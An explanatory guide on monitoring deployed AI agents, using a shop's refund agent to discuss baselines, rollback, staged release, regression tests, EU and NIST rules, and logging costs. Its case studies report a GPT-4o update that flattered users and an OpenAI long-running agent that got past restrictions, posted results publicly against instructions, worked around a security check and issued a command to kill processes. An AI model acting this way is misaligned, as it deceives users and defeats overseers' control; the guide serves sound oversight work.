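More frequent web searches can be wanted, harmless or harmful. The shop might want them if it had told the agent to look for product recalls. They would be harmless if they cost little and the answers stayed correct, but harmful if the agent put customers' names and addresses into its queries. The shop should compare the new behaviour with the required behaviours listed for its regression suite, then look at outcomes and costs for each slice of customers.

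If the change is acceptable, someone has to approve a new baseline. The developer who made the change should not do this, because they have a reason to regard it as normal. The head of customer service could approve most changes to the support agent, and whoever is responsible for payments or privacy could approve those that affect refunds or personal data. The approver should record the cause, the evidence and the date. If nobody can explain a change, the shop should keep the old baseline even if the new behaviour looks harmless, because the behaviour may still be changing.

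This division of responsibility is only a suggestion. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) treat the question of who should monitor as unsettled.

### Choosing a response

When the possible harm is serious, the shop should contain it before finding the cause. Weak evidence can justify a step that is cheap and easy to reverse. For example, if there is a 30% chance that the new version overpays by $2,000 a day, waiting another day costs $600 on average, so a $300 rollback is worthwhile before anyone is sure.

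Narrower permissions are useful when the shop knows which action is harmful but not why the agent is taking it. Lowering the refund limit from $100 to $20 reduces the loss whether the cause is the model, an instruction or a faulty tool, but staff then have to handle more claims.

Human review suits infrequent actions that need judgement. If the agent pays 160 refunds a day and each takes two minutes to check, reviewing them all takes more than five hours. Too many reviews also make people careless. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts receive thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss important ones, and 71% of staff in security operations centres suffer burnout. The shop could limit review to refunds above $50.

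Rollback is justified when the problem began with a release and the previous version was acceptable. It has to be quick, so the operator needs to keep the old instructions, tools and model version ready to run. Kujanpää and colleagues describe a warehouse agent in which staff can replace or restore a tool version by changing a setting, without retraining the agent.

A rollback doesn't recover refunds the agent has already paid or remove notes it has stored. The old version will also take over open conversations in which the new one may have gone wrong, and Menon and colleagues found that models can continue in the direction set by an earlier model. The shop should delete the suspect notes and hand the affected conversations to staff.

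Staged release limits the harm from faults that testing missed. The shop gives the new version to 5% of customers, then to larger groups if nothing goes wrong. At 1,000 runs a day, the first group produces 50 runs. If the new version does something harmful in 1% of runs, the shop has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once within six days. It would expect about three harmful runs in that time, compared with 60 if it had released the version to everyone. The drawback is that rarer faults would take weeks to appear in so small a group.

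A comparison group makes those early results easier to interpret. The shop assigns customers at random to the old or new version over the same days, so the courier, season and prices are the same for both groups. A rise in the refund rate from 16% to 27% is probably due to the new version if it occurs only in that version's group, and probably not if it occurs in both.

The shop should assign whole customers to a version, rather than single runs, so that nobody switches versions during a conversation. It should also keep the two versions' stored notes separate, because notes from the new version could change the old one's behaviour. The comparison is worth running when traffic varies a lot or the expected effect is small. A single leaked address is enough reason to stop a release without running the comparison.

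If even a small live group is too risky, the shop can run the new version in shadow, giving it live requests but blocking its actions. Kujanpää and colleagues do this with the warehouse agent before each promotion, and people review the cases where its output differs from the live version's. Shadow running is less informative for conversations, because the customer sees and responds to only the old version's replies.

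### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

A comparison group can also support the wrong decision. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, that the company rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. GPT-4o was answering as a chatbot, but a company releasing an agent faces the same decision.

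The update generally did well in OpenAI's evaluations on fixed datasets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

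None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and its written rules for its models discouraged sycophantic behaviour. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that those rules had an entire section on the subject.

A larger comparison group probably wouldn't have helped. OpenAI judged the group's experience partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had also added such ratings as a reward in training. The test was therefore likely to favour the behaviour that the training had encouraged. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem.

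OpenAI watched early use for two days and by Sunday 27 April saw that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it edited the model's instructions, which was quick and reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the user tests look good;
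- add tests for sycophancy to the release process;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before release;
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise is the most important and the hardest to apply. The testers were right this time, but OpenAI doesn't report how often they doubt updates that turn out to be fine. A team could record its testers' doubts before each release and check a month later which ones were justified, to learn how much weight to give them.

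### OpenAI's pause of a long-running agent

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods. A limited number of staff used it under monitoring. The model often kept looking for ways around restrictions, whereas earlier models stopped and returned to the user.

In one case, the model spent an hour getting past its restrictions and then posted its results on a public site, although its user had told it to report them only internally. In another, a security check blocked the model while it was trying to obtain other systems' private solutions, and it worked around the check. Individual steps could look acceptable even when the sequence led to something no user would have approved. OpenAI's existing release tests had not captured these failures.

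OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long runs. It also built a monitor that checks the whole trace so far for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's limit or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the run and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm is false. OpenAI also gave users a better view of what the agent had done.

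Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The size of the improvement is unclear because OpenAI gives no counts and the model didn't always repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the replay.

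The severity ratings are also open to question. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out. A team that rates its own incidents should consider what each action would have done if it had succeeded.

OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed. That is weak evidence without the number of runs, especially for a model that is good at finding gaps in its restrictions. The case supports starting with limited access, since OpenAI could pause a small internal trial quickly. But even though OpenAI soon withdrew the public post, other people had already used the results.

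### Turning an incident into a regression test

Suppose the shop finds that its agent has put a customer's address into a web search. To make a regression test from this incident, it can:

1. Save the trace, the agent's version and the state of the order database, and replace personal details with invented ones.
2. Remove parts of the conversation one at a time, and keep only what the failure needs.
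3. Write a check for the general rule. Here, no search query may contain a customer's name, address or order number. A check for the exact query would miss the next leak.
4. Confirm that the test fails on the faulty version and passes on the repaired one. Recorded tool results can help to reproduce the failure.
5. Write variants with other products, languages and customers, and keep some of them hidden from the people making the repair.

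If the faulty agent leaks an address in 3% of runs, step 4 needs 99 runs of the repaired agent for a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak if the rate is unchanged.

OpenAI reports that doing better on tests derived from incidents also led to safer behaviour in live use, though it gives no figures. But a suite made only of past incidents contains only failures that someone noticed, so it omits the kinds of failure that the monitors miss. Once the developers have fixed each fault, the agent will pass nearly every test, and they will learn little about a new version from its score.

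Past incidents, like replayed traffic, can't show the failures that a new ability makes possible. Earlier OpenAI models gave up when they met a barrier, so their incidents could not have included an hour of attempts to get past one. The shop should write new tests whenever it adds a tool or a more capable model. It can also count how many new incidents an existing test should have caught. If it counts only 2 out of 12, the suite needs more kinds of cases, not just the other ten incidents.

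### What the EU requires and NIST advises

The EU's AI Act requires providers to monitor AI systems that it classes as high-risk after their release. The provider here is the company responsible for the system, which may not be the supplier of its model. Article 72, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems*, requires providers to set up a documented monitoring system in proportion to the risks. The monitoring system must actively collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that providers can check whether it still complies with the Act. The European Commission's *Recital 155* gives the purpose as learning from use and taking corrective action in time, and adds that monitoring should cover interactions with other AI systems where relevant.

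In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric identification and the administration of justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

The start date of the monitoring duty itself is less clear, because the regulation did not delay Article 72. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore treats monitoring and serious-incident reporting as obligations since 2 August 2026 for some Annex I products. However, the regulation did delay the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the duty seems unlikely to have much effect until those rules apply. Companies with such products should take legal advice rather than rely on either reading.

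Systems already on the market when the delayed rules take effect come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. A company that replaces its agent's model after that date will have to judge whether the replacement is a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

Each provider must also write a monitoring plan. The original Act required the Commission to issue a binding template by February 2026. The new regulation instead requires guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, only three months before the Annex III rules apply. The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, so it is unlikely to need a plan. A company using an agent in a listed area has good reason to start recording baselines before the template is published.

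NIST's report, by Rao and colleagues, divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system works as intended, whether the service stays available, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and wider effects on society. A change in refunds belongs to the first area and a delay in the order lookup to the second. The report draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US agencies. It sets no requirements.

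The workshop participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring and often didn't know what to measure. One said it was also unclear what to do once a monitor detected an anomaly. The workshop report is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't test which methods work. A team can address part of this problem itself by writing down, for each alarm, who investigates it and who may stop the agent.

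### Where logging conflicts with privacy and cost

Finding the cause of an alarm is easiest with complete traces, but these contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that even with names removed, customers may still be identifiable from the times and details of their activity. They also report that privacy law and promises to business customers can prevent companies from sharing their logs. An investigation may therefore stall if a shop has the conversation and its model supplier has the server records.

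Srikumar and Nguyen argue that storing every model call, reasoning step and tool call is impractically expensive for uses such as a bank's customer checks. They recommend logging less detail and monitoring high-risk agents more heavily than low-risk ones. They also want privacy protections built into the log format from the start, including rules on who can read the logs and how long the company keeps them.

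Two-stage monitors, like the one Pallakonda and colleagues tested, also save money because they run the expensive check only on suspicious cases. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic used this approach for its classifiers, which look for policy violations in a model's output, and cut the extra computing cost from 23% to about 1%.

Sampling the logs is riskier. If the shop kept one run in 1,000, as network engineers may do with packets, an action that occurs once in 10,000 runs would enter its records about once every 27 years. The shop should therefore keep a short record of every refund, email and address lookup, and store full conversations only for a sample of runs and for those that trigger an alarm. It could delete the full conversations after, say, 90 days and keep the action counts for long-term comparisons. It could not apply new checks to deleted conversations, so it should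 also keep a small set of baseline traces with invented personal details.
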